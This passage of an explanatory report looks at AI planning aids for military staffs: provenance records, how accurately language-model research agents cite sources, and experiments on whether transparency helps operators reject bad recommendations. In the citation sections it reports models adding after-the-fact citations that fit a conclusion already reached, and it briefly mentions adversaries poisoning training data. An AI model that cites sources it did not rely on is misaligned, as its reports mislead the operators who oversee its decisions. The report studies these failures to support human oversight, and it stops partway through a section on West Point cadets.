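A rule that lowers confidence when a source is old works only if the software has the right date. In the resupply example, the display lists a bridge survey nine days old. Suppose army engineers wrote that survey at their desks, using a load limit from an inspection three years ago. The rule would make a small deduction for nine days instead of a large one for three years.

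### What a provenance record holds

To prevent this mistake, a provenance record has to include the date someone looked at the bridge as well as the date of the document. It also needs each item's origin, every change that people or software made to it (such as a translation, summary or unit conversion), the version of any model that processed it, and the name of whoever approved the result.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for such records, called PROV, in 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, build each record from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a printed map. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. Six kinds of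 link cover most of the bridge survey's history:

| PROV link | What it connects | In the resupply example |
|---|---|---|
| used | Activity to entity | The engineers' desk review used the three-year-old inspection |
| wasGeneratedBy | Entity to activity | The desk review produced the nine-day-old report |
| wasDerivedFrom | Entity to entity | The report took its load limit from the inspection |
| wasAssociatedWith | Activity to agent | An engineer captain carried out the review |
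| wasAttributedTo | Entity to agent | The engineer battalion issued the report |
| actedOnBehalfOf | Agent to agent | The captain acted for the battalion |

The planner counts as an agent and can have its own provenance record with a version history. Entities have fixed aspects, so yesterday's weather forecast and today's should be separate entities, with neither overwriting the other.

The hardest link to fill in is wasDerivedFrom. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. PROV can record a derivation but has no rule for deciding when one has occurred. Engineers can trace which numbers entered a search planner's calculation, but with a language model, a log can show that the survey was among the documents the model received, not whether it affected the answer.

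### Two reports from one inspection

Suppose the display supports the claim "The bridge can bear the trucks" with two sources, the engineers' report from nine days ago and an ally's route assessment from five days ago. An operator with time to follow the links back would find this:

1. The planner took the load limit from the engineers' report and treated the ally's assessment as confirmation.
2. The engineers took the limit from the inspection three years ago.
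3. The ally took it from a road database.
4. A clerk had copied the database entry from the same inspection.

Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one piece of information comes back by another path and appears to confirm itself. It can change the decision. Suppose the bridge has an even chance of being sound before any report arrives, and engineers are three times as likely to report it sound when it is as when it isn't. One report raises the odds that it is sound to 3 to 1, or 75%. Two independent reports would raise them to 9 to 1, or 90%, but a copy adds nothing, so the figure should have stayed at 75%. If the inspection is old enough that the report is only one and a half times as likely when the bridge is sound, the odds are 3 to 2, or 60%. That is below the two-in-three threshold, so the trucks should go south.

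Software could detect that reports share a source by following each report's derivation links back to see whether they lead to the same place. This would fail if the clerk had retyped the figure from paper without recording a link. Even then, finding the same oddly precise load limit in two documents would be a reason to suspect a shared source.

### How language models attach citations

A language model can draw on documents from outside its training data through a method called retrieval:

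1. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers.
3. It gives the model the question and those passages, each with a label.
4. The model writes an answer and puts labels after its claims.
5. The display turns each label into a link.

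The model generates the labels like any other text, so step 4 doesn't guarantee that a label belongs to the claim before it. An *unsupported* citation leads to a passage that doesn't support the claim, such as one that gives the bridge's length but not its load limit. An *after-the-fact* citation leads to a passage that supports the claim but that the model didn't use to reach its answer. The model may have learned the load limit in training, or chosen the northern route because of a remark about the commander's preference, and then found a passage to fit. Some systems work this way by design. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods that write the text first and add the citations later.

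An operator who reads the cited passage can catch an unsupported citation, but one added after the fact will look correct. This may do no harm for a single fact, since the passage does support it. It is more serious if the model reached its conclusion first and cited only sources that supported it. It also causes trouble when the engineers replace the survey, because an answer that never depended on the old survey may not change with the new one. Testers can look for after-the-fact citations by altering the passage and running the model again, as they do with written reasons. The citation tests that follow measure only whether the source supports the claim.

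### How often the source supports the claim

Onweller and colleagues at PwC had 14 models use web sources to write reports on research questions. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the facts. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to relevant pages, but only 48% supported the claim. An operator who checked only that a link opened a relevant page would therefore learn very little about whether the claim was true.

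Models cited sources less accurately when they were allowed to do more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. If so, a staff that tells its planning tool to read everything available may get a less reliable account of the documents' contents.

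These percentages may be too low. A language model did the judging, and only 50 to 100 of its verdicts were checked by hand. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been meant for all of them.

Other tests produced quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with web search, and a 2026 test, DRACO, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues drew some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, so the gap probably comes more from stricter checking than from worse models. A long list of sources is also a poor sign of quality. In *DeepResearch Bench*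 (2025), Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research had the most supported citations, about 111 per report, but was less accurate than Perplexity's agent.

All these scores depend on what the testers count. If a plan contains ten factual claims, four with sound citations and six with none, all its citations are sound but only 40% of its claims have one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of claims with sound citations for three leading open-source research systems, which was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. On a larger set of questions, 64.5% of AI-Q's claims had sound citations and 87.6% of its citations were sound, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the higher figure.

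### Summaries that pass through several agents

Research systems like these divide the work among several AI agents, with one searching, another writing notes, and an orchestrator assembling the final report. The language-model trial at the Army's staff college divided its work similarly, and its briefing agent never saw the original order. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, and they traced errors in the final reports back to the agents that introduced them.

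In AI-Q, only 3.8% of the extracts copied from a single document lost important context. But 62% of sentences summarising several search results had an error, as did 71% of sentences in the researcher agent's notes. These errors include missing citations as well as false statements. The researcher agent ran on a weaker model than the orchestrator, so repeated summarising may not be the only cause. The orchestrator made fewer errors per sentence, but it introduced 85% of the errors in the final report. Most of these were lost or incomplete citations, and about three in ten were claims that its inputs did not support.

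MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another agent's notes as if they were a source. An operator who followed such a citation would be reading a summary written by the system itself.

Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the original documents instead of notes. The share of claims with sound citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The share of citations that were sound rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The automated judge behind the tracing matched the human verdict on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Still, it makes sense for a planning display to show the exact sentence from the original document beside the claim, so an operator can compare the two in seconds.

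A group of mostly Army officers, writing in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, proposes "axiomatic AI", which would retrieve facts from doctrine, technical manuals and logistics databases and apply formal logic to them instead of predicting text. They object that language models supply sources but can't reliably distinguish authoritative doctrine from commentary. Citation tests miss this problem because they check only whether a page supports the claim, not whether the page is credible. But the proposal is untested, and even a trusted database can contain outdated records, such as a three-year-old inspection.

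### How intelligence analysts cite and grade sources

American intelligence analysts already have rules for citing sources. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as ICD 206, requires a numbered citation each time an analyst names a source or a judgement depends on one. The citation should point to the most original usable source, which for the bridge is the inspection rather than the two documents that repeated it. It must give the originator, title, date and an identifier that readers can use to retrieve the source. Analysts must also describe anything about a source that affects a particular judgement, such as possible deception, bias or limited access, and note when its information is much older than its publication date.

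ICD 206 separates the sources behind a judgement from background reading, which goes in a second, optional list. This resembles the PROV distinction between deriving something from a document and merely using the document. The directive also strongly encourages a short statement of which sources matter most and which corroborate or conflict with one another. For the bridge, that statement could be "Both documents rely on a single inspection from three years ago."

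Like ICD 203, the directive does not cover planning software. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists it with a date of January 2015, and an archived official list includes a notice that intelligence policies are under review. Federal News Network reports that a further standard, signed in December 2024, covers how to cite generative AI and other AI services. ODNI also has a machine-readable citation format, which planning software could presumably adopt.

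Many intelligence services also use a letter to grade a source's reliability and a number to grade the credibility of the particular report. This system is often called the Admiralty Code, and Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* traces it to John Godfrey, Britain's director of naval intelligence around the time of the Second World War.

| Letter | Source | Number | Report |
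|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Someone who mistook the ally's assessment for independent confirmation might grade the engineers' report A1. On learning that both relied on the same inspection, they would have to change the 1, because no independent source had confirmed the report. The code also doesn't record the age of information, so a three-year-old inspection can still be graded A.

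People don't read the grades consistently either. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts rate information that carried Admiralty grades. When the two grades conflicted, as with a reliable source and an improbable report, the same person's repeated ratings were less consistent than when the grades agreed. Ratings of trustworthiness also depended more on the source's reliability than on the information's credibility. If an AI planner printed "A5" beside a threat report, some operators might therefore trust the report mainly because of the A. If it also briefly explained why the report seems improbable, they could check that reason.

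### Secret, merged and planted sources

Some operators may not see who the source was. ICD 206 lets analysts leave out parts of a citation that are too secret for the document, as long as a reader with the right clearance could still find the source. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for versions at the lowest classification that still protects sources and methods. An operator might see only "a reliable source, two days ago". If two such lines describe the same informant, the operator will probably count them as two sources. Software with access to the full records could add "these reports share a source" without naming anyone, although that note could also help an enemy who captured the screen.

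Merging data can unintentionally erase the record of its sources. Suppose three sensors count 2, 3 and 10 enemy vehicles near the northern road, and the software stores only the average, 5. If the third sensor turns out to have counted decoys, the correct average is 2.5, but nobody can work that out from the 5 alone. The system has to store the separate counts and the formula so that it can correct the average and recalculate everything that relied on it, including the threat score and perhaps the choice of road.

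Provenance is weaker protection against deliberate deception. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could corrupt a model's training data or feed false sensor readings to a system in use. A digital signature can show which device sent an image and that nobody has altered it since, but the camera may have photographed a decoy. A captured map can have a perfect record from the moment soldiers found it and still have been planted by the enemy. But once someone discovers the deception, staff can use the record to find every plan that used the map.

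### What to show in seconds and what to keep for years

ICD 206 lets analysts issue an urgent product for a military operation without full sourcing, provided they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. The reissued version helps investigators, but it comes long after the operation has started. A planning system that saves links to its sources as it works has less need for this delay than an analyst who has to type endnotes.

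An operator with a few minutes needs sources only for claims that could change the decision. The length of the northern road, for example, is unlikely to be disputed. For the bridge, one line would be enough: "Load limit from one inspection, three years ago; two later reports repeat it." This shows how many independent sources there are and when the bridge was last inspected, and the original sentence can be one click away. Even with the full chain of documents, clerks and databases, the operator would still end up calling the engineers.

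An investigator needs the full chain, along with the data as they stood at the time, the model's version and settings, the passages it retrieved, and the output of every agent involved. Running the system again may not reproduce the recommendation, because a language model can give a different answer to the same question and the supplier may have withdrawn the version used. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs as well as reasoning traces. Investigators would need both, since written reasons can leave out what changed the answer.

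The log should also include the screen as the operator saw it. Otherwise an investigator reading the full record could blame the operator for ignoring an inspection date that was never on the screen. People whose conduct is in question should not be able to edit the log. One safeguard is to give each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Someone could still recalculate all the codes, so a copy of the log should be kept elsewhere for comparison.

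Agencies also have to decide how long to keep these records. For sources that may disappear, such as web pages and chat sessions, ICD 206 generally requires agencies to keep a record for at least a year, but an inquiry into a failed operation could easily start later than that. The times in the log are also worth keeping. If the operator approved the northern route four seconds after the screen opened, the approval is poor evidence that anyone read where the load limit came from.

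## Laboratory experiments with operators in defence tasks

Showing reasons, confidence and sources prevents a bad decision only if the operator uses them to reject a bad recommendation. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have tested whether people do this in a series of experiments in which participants, mostly students, choose uncrewed vehicles for military missions. The researchers designed the displays in consultation with Australian defence officials. Because they write every mission, they know which recommendations are correct, and can separately measure how often participants accept correct ones (the hit rate) and reject incorrect ones (the correct rejection rate).

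### Plan A or Plan B

The aid in these experiments is called the Recommender. In the version used in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), each mission offers two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Three numbers describe each vehicle: how long it would take to reach the search area, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it would burn. Lower is better for all three. A panel shows each number's weight for that mission, for instance 80%, 10% and 10%. A map shows four environmental factors, such as rain, but only those on a vehicle's path affect its numbers.

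The Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. The participant has 25 seconds to choose, then learns whether the Recommender was right and whether their own choice was right. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant factor, miscalculated the effect of one, or both.

Suppose time counts for 80%. A drone would take 18 minutes plus 6 for rain on its path, or 24 in total, while a ground vehicle would take 20. The ground vehicle is the better choice, but the Recommender leaves out the rain and proposes the drone. The less transparent display shows the participant this advice and how the aid ranked the importance of the three numbers. The more transparent display adds bar charts of the aid's calculations. The drone's bar shows 18 minutes with no rain symbol above it, and a green outline marks it as the faster vehicle.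 Anyone who compares the chart with the map can see that the rain is missing.

The less transparent display roughly matches level 1 of the SAT model, and the other covers all three levels. To stop participants from rejecting every plan with a visible mistake, the researchers also put harmless errors into the calculations behind a tenth of the correct recommendations.

These conditions favour transparency. The charts faithfully show what the Recommender calculated, including its mistakes, and the map contains everything needed to check them. An operator reading a language model's reasons can't assume they show how the model reached its answer, and an operator deciding whether to send trucks over a distant bridge doesn't have all the information needed to check the advice.

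### More good plans accepted, hardly any more bad ones caught

Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students complete 100 missions with each display. The hit rate rose from about 86% to 91% with the more transparent one. The correct rejection rate was 72% with one and 73% with the other, a difference that could easily be chance. (One table in the paper appears to have the two hit rates the wrong way round, but the text and a more detailed table agree that transparency raised them.)

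For 1,000 recommendations from an aid that is right 75% of the time, those rates give the following results.

| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans rejected, out of 750 | 105 | about 68 |
| Wrong plans accepted, out of 250 | 70 | about 68 |
| Total errors | 175 | 135 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the first row. If a needless detour takes 3 hours and a trip to a closed bridge takes 6, as in the resupply example, the errors would waste 735 hours with the less transparent display and about 608 with the more transparent one. Fewer needless detours would account for almost nine tenths of that reduction, which is a real benefit for a supply battalion. If accepting a wrong plan means bombing the wrong building, the relevant improvement is the two or three extra wrong plans caught per thousand, which was not distinguishable from zero in the experiment.

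The paper's title is still accurate by the usual measure. Psychologists summarise how well someone tells good advice from bad with a figure called sensitivity, or *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(share of wrong plans accepted),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The average rates give

- less transparent: *z*(0.86) − *z*(0.28) = 1.08 + 0.58 = 1.66
- more transparent: *z*(0.91) − *z*(0.27) = 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95.

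(Tatasciore and colleagues calculated *d*′ for each participant and then averaged, which gives 1.81 and 2.15.) The students became better at telling good plans from bad, but they also became more inclined to agree with the aid, so their rate of rejecting wrong plans barely changed. If *d*′ had risen by the same amount without that shift towards agreement, the correct rejection rate would have reached about 77%, with a hit rate of 89%. A supplier who reports only *d*′, or only total accuracy, can therefore claim an improvement even when operators catch almost no more errors.

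These results give some support to Wood's worry that explanations could make a system seem safer than it is. Trust ratings rose from 2.41 to 2.60 out of 5 although the aid was no more reliable, and the students made correct decisions about a second faster. But they did not accept more wrong plans.

It is also unclear how much the aid helped. In 20 practice missions without it, the students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. With the aid, the rates above work out to 82.5% on the less transparent display and 86.5% on the more transparent one. The comparison is rough because the students were still learning during practice. But an aid that is right less often than its user can only help if its advice is easy to check.

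### Confidence labels

About half of the students also saw a label describing the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%. Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't. Poor calibration can't explain this, because the labels were accurate.

The students did pay attention to the confidence labels. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted 91% of right plans and rejected 64% of wrong ones. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% and rejected 74%. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so 1,000 recommendations would include 500 with each label, of which 50 of the highly confident ones and 200 of the somewhat confident ones would be wrong. The students would accept 18 of the 50 and 52 of the 200, or 70 in all, about the same as the 68 that students without labels would accept.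 Compared with those students, they were more cautious about somewhat confident advice but less cautious about highly confident advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Students were more likely to accept a wrong plan if it was labelled "highly confident", and the more transparent display did not significantly change this.

An older experiment had a more encouraging result. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for decisions about ice forming on their aircraft in flight. As Tatasciore and colleagues describe it, pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid was right in 89% of cases when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low, so a pilot who rejected all low-confidence advice would be right three times in four without checking anything. Some pilots reported doing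 this, which meant they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was correct. By contrast, rejecting everything the Recommender marked "somewhat confident" would be right only 40% of the time.

A confidence figure is thus most useful for identifying advice that is probably wrong. An operator can use a figure between 60% and 90% to decide where to look, but not what to do, and still has to find the error.

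Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested percentages instead of labels. Participants used advice from an aid called Caskade to steer a simulated ship away from a collision. In one experiment, half of the 56 psychology students saw a confidence percentage beside each recommendation. Caskade's advice was right in 24 of the 32 scenarios that called for a turn.

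| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was right | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The last column covers both groups. The confidence figures did not significantly affect how often students followed the advice or how far apart the ships passed. Students who saw the figures followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who did not. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the figures helped students catch errors.

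The confidence figures may have been too similar to be much use. Caskade's accuracy fell by about 41 points from easy scenarios to hard ones, but its highest and lowest confidence figures were only 15 points apart. A student who saw 67% had little reason to suspect that the advice was wrong four times in ten. So this result is stronger evidence against narrowly spaced confidence figures than against confidence figures in general.

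In their other experiment, with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues explained the aid in advance. Navigation rules generally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, so students in an earlier study had often refused correct advice to turn left. The researchers changed Caskade to take the rules into account and told the new students that it did. These students followed correct left-turn advice 61% of the time, up from 48% in the earlier study, and wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. This is one of the few results in which people became better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. But the two groups came from separate studies, the algorithm changed along with the instructions, and each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

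The experiment also shows that a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for counting decisions. The correlation between students' stated trust and how often they followed the advice was 0.45, so stated trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Why a reliable aid goes unchecked

People also adjust their checking to an aid's record. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 participants 120 missions each, with up to a minute per mission. The Recommender was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the rest. They didn't know these figures but were told either that errors might be "relatively common" or that they might occur occasionally. One display showed the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and the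 other also showed which environmental factors it had counted and how much weight it gave each.

The fuller display mostly prevented disuse. With the simpler display, participants had a lower hit rate when the aid was less reliable, but with the fuller one, reliability made no significant difference. Participants had to do more to score a hit than in the 2024 experiment, because they had to say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate as well as accept the right plan.

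Misuse, or accepting wrong plans, was harder to reduce. With the fuller display, participants rejected 76% of wrong plans when the aid was 65% reliable but only 65% when it was 90% reliable.

Gegoff and colleagues explain the drop using theories of how people supervise machines. According to these theories, people look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort. In symbols, checking is worthwhile when

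*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*,

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss that this would prevent, and *k* the cost of checking. Suppose a check of the route takes 10 minutes, finds 80% of errors and saves 6 hours each time it finds one. With an aid that is right 65% of the time, an average check saves 101 minutes. At 90% it saves 29 minutes. At 98% it saves just under 6, less than it costs, so an operator who wants to save time would stop checking.

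On this account, an operator can sensibly stop reading the reasons on the screen, and adding more won't help once that has happened. Making checks quicker should help because it lowers *k*, and so should making the operator aware when *L* is large. A ten-minute check is worth doing to avoid an unlawful strike, even if the aid is nearly always right.

Less checking doesn't make the reliable aid worse overall. If the two aids proposed exactly 350 and 100 wrong plans per 1,000, participants would accept 84 from the less reliable aid and 35 from the more reliable one. But an official who assumed that people would check both equally well would have predicted 24, not 35. Zerilli's warning that an AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable overstates the problem in this case, though a test of the aid alone would understate it. (The 350 and 100 are upper limits for the actual experiment, which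 also counted an aid as unreliable when it gave false information but still proposed the right plan.)

The evidence for the drop is fairly weak. The effect of reliability did not depend significantly on the display (*p* = .12). Gegoff and colleagues' planned comparison, within the fuller display alone, gave *p* = .02, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about .04. Each participant with the 90% reliable aid also saw at most 12 wrong plans, so one mistake changed their correct rejection rate by at least 8 percentage points.

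The attention account doesn't explain everything either. With the simpler display, correct rejections did not depend on the aid's reliability, although people had just as much reason to relax. The simpler charts may have made errors hard to find however closely people looked, so that the fuller ones helped only those who had a reason to look. Gegoff and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell participants who ignored the information from those who read it and didn't understand it. Eye tracking would help to distinguish them. In the earlier research that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, one eye-tracking study found that people looked at a display for longer when it showed more about the aid's reasoning, and another found no difference.

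### Experiments that disagree

Other researchers have found both better and worse results with similar tasks. Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) found that people used an aid for uncrewed vehicles more accurately when it showed more of its reasoning. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the extra information did not slow them down or add to their workload. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues includes an experiment in which transparency raised both correct acceptances and correct rejections. But Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that participants rejected fewer wrong plans when the display was more transparent and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

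So more transparency can increase, reduce or hardly change the number of errors caught. Differences in display design may explain some of this variation. Gegoff and colleagues note that several earlier displays used text, while theirs used symbols and bar charts that people can read quickly. A paragraph of reasons takes more effort to check, and may also persuade the operator.

The review covers 17 experiments published up to the start of 2021, nine of them on military tasks. The overall trend favours transparency, and only two experiments found that it added to mental workload. But people responded to proposals, as the operator of an AI planning system does, in only six experiments. In the others they supervised or watched an automated system. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and the experiments measured performance in different ways, so the number that favoured transparency is weak evidence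 of its effect on wrong plans.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments from their own research programme in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which gives the best single estimate for the Recommender task. Across the experiments, more transparency raised hit rates and sensitivity but had no significant effect on correct rejection rates. It also made people more inclined to agree with the aid. With more transparency, people also decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the aid more in the experiments that measured these outcomes.

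This makes it unlikely that the 2024 result was due to chance. The pooled analysis also includes two new experiments with disappointing results, so the team did not select only its successes. But all six experiments used much the same task and came from overlapping groups of researchers, so they provide much evidence about the Recommender and less about other aids.

In the team's earlier work, time pressure and competing tasks, both normal in a headquarters, also reduced accuracy. Tatasciore and colleagues report that greater transparency did not make up for either.

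### Removing the recommendation, or letting people ask for reasons

If people stop reading reasons once they have an answer, designers could show the information without the answer. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students. Each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Depending on the group, the screen showed no extra analysis, the system's scores for each vehicle, or those scores with the calculations behind them.

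The students chose the right vehicle 85% of the time without recommendations and 89% of the time with them, even though the recommendations were right on only 82.5% of missions.

Students seemed to check the system's information slightly more carefully without recommendations. They correctly judged whether it was accurate on 94% of missions, against 93% with recommendations. The difference was statistically significant, but too small to justify a four-point loss in the accuracy of their choices. The extra analysis improved choices only when it came with a recommendation, raising accuracy to 91%, but this finding is tentative because the test of whether the benefit depended on recommendations was not significant.

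These figures measure total accuracy, so they can't show whether people would approve fewer wrong plans without recommendations. For a weapon, an army might accept lower total accuracy in return for fewer wrong approvals.

In their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues kept the recommendation but let people decide when to see the reasons, reasoning that someone who asks for an explanation is more likely to read it. In the first, 73 students had fixed displays on some missions and chose how much the display would show on others. In the second, 88 students could open the fuller display at any time with one click.

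The students asked for the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although asking caused no delay. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never asked for it, and 16 always did. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult. But having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than the fixed displays did, nor did it improve correct rejection rates.

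In the first experiment, students lost more of their cash bonus for a wrong choice on missions marked high-risk. They asked for the fuller display on 40% of those missions and 37% of the low-risk ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This does not fit the attention account, which predicts more checking when more is at stake. However, Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same kind of bonus in which people checked more and rejected wrong advice more often on high-risk missions. A few dollars may also be too little to show how people behave when lives depend on the decision.

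These results are a problem for designers who plan to keep an AI planner's reasons one click away. This saves space, and the last section's suggestion about original source documents relies on it. But when a recommendation is wrong, the decision may still look easy, and the operator then sees no reason to click. The age of a bridge survey should therefore be on the main screen. None of these experiments tested cognitive forcing, a method studied in civilian work that makes people commit to their own answer before seeing the aid's.

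### What students and two-option tasks leave out

Most participants were students aged about 20 who took part for course credit or small payments and had about an hour or less of training. They were still learning during the experiments. In the second of the 2025 experiments on choosing a display, the more transparent display made no difference in the first block of 50 missions but improved sensitivity in the last block. A short experiment could therefore underestimate how much trained operators would gain from transparency.

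Students also have no outside knowledge to compare with the aid's reasons, because everything relevant to the Recommender task is already on the screen. An officer who knows that a bridge floods every spring might benefit much more from seeing the reasons than these students did, and these experiments cannot measure that benefit.

Having only two plans makes it too easy to recover from a bad recommendation. If Plan A is wrong, Plan B is always right, so an operator can't replace one bad plan with another, which is Chen and colleagues' fifth outcome. With two options, random guessing would reject half of the wrong plans, which makes a correct rejection rate of 72% less impressive than it sounds, though guessing would also reject half of the right ones.

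The Recommender was unreliable on 10% to 35% of missions, depending on the experiment, and participants could find every error by comparing the calculation with the map. They never had to notice that a report was out of date, that two sources were copies of each other or that an enemy had planted a decoy. Rare errors are also hard to study, because an aid that was right 99% of the time would give each participant only about two wrong plans in 200 missions, and researchers would need very large groups to measure how often people caught them.

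Participants also learned after each mission whether the aid had been right, so they could work out how far to trust it. Operators in the field seldom get such quick or clear feedback.

Using experts would remove some of these limits, but only four of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review clearly did so, and two of those counted ordinary drivers as experts. In another experiment, Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators. Showing what individual automated components were doing helped the operators respond faster and spot problems. But when an automated system ran the whole plant, adding separate displays of its activity brought no clear benefit, and the operators noticed fewer faults and checked the plant's condition less often. An AI that drafts a whole plan is more like the system that ran the plant than like an individual component.

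## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and officers

Soldiers and officers might make better use of an aid's reasons than the students in the Recommender experiments did, because they know things that aren't on the screen and train for decisions under pressure. But they also work in organisations that expect them to follow procedure, which could make them more likely to accept whatever the aid proposes. Few published experiments could settle this, and the reported results of the largest one cover how readily people approved recommendations, not how many errors they caught.

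### Israeli personnel deciding on strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments that Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI targeting system in military use and had participants decide whether to approve strikes. The intelligence behind a strike came from the system for some participants and from human analysts for others.

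Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information eliminated this gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. The study's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the slightly weaker claim that explanatory features reduced the aversion, and adds that they led to more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations.

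According to a reader's comment below Schneier's post, only the second experiment included explanatory material, with three points of source data for each strike scenario. If so, participants saw something more like a short list of sources than an account of the system's reasoning. The effect of explanation would also have been estimated by comparing two separate experiments, so any other difference between them could have contributed to it.

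In the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers say they asked whether decision-makers defer more to intelligence from AI or from people. None of the sources (that description, the abstract and Shereshevsky's account) mentions a strike that participants should have rejected because the recommendation was wrong, or gives a correct rejection rate. Without that rate, the results are evidence only about acceptance, and they don't show whether explanations helped people make better decisions.

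In a hypothetical experiment, officers review 100 proposed strikes, of which 80 rest on sound intelligence and 20 do not. They approve 50 when they see bare recommendations and 60 when they also see the source data. The approval rate rises from 50% to 60% whether the ten extra strikes are all sound, in which case the source data reduced disuse, or all unsound, in which case it increased misuse.

The gap may have closed because approval of the system's strikes rose, or because approval of the human analysts' strikes fell once participants saw how little evidence supported them. The second result could be just as valuable, since an army also needs to avoid bombing the wrong building on a human analyst's advice.

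The finding of no automation bias depends on the comparison with human analysts. Suppose 60 of 100 proposals should be approved, and participants approve 80 when the proposals come from analysts and 70 when they come from the system. They trust the system less than the analysts, which looks like algorithm aversion, but they still approve at least ten of its proposals that they should have rejected, so they rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. Shereshevsky is right that legal scholars have often assumed automation bias without testing for it. His experiments weaken the claim that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine, but they do not establish whether soldiers approve too many of its targets.

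The same commenter says approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy. These traits have no bearing on whether the intelligence is right, which is another reason not to treat approval as a sign of good judgement.

Survey participants also know that researchers will study their answers, and they have no queue of targets to review. Press reports on Gaza describe quite different conditions, with targets approved in 20 seconds.

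### West Point cadets and aircraft silhouettes

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) did use advice with a known right answer. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Lauren Kahn works at CSET, and Michael Horowitz is the former official who presented the 2023 weapons directive to reporters.

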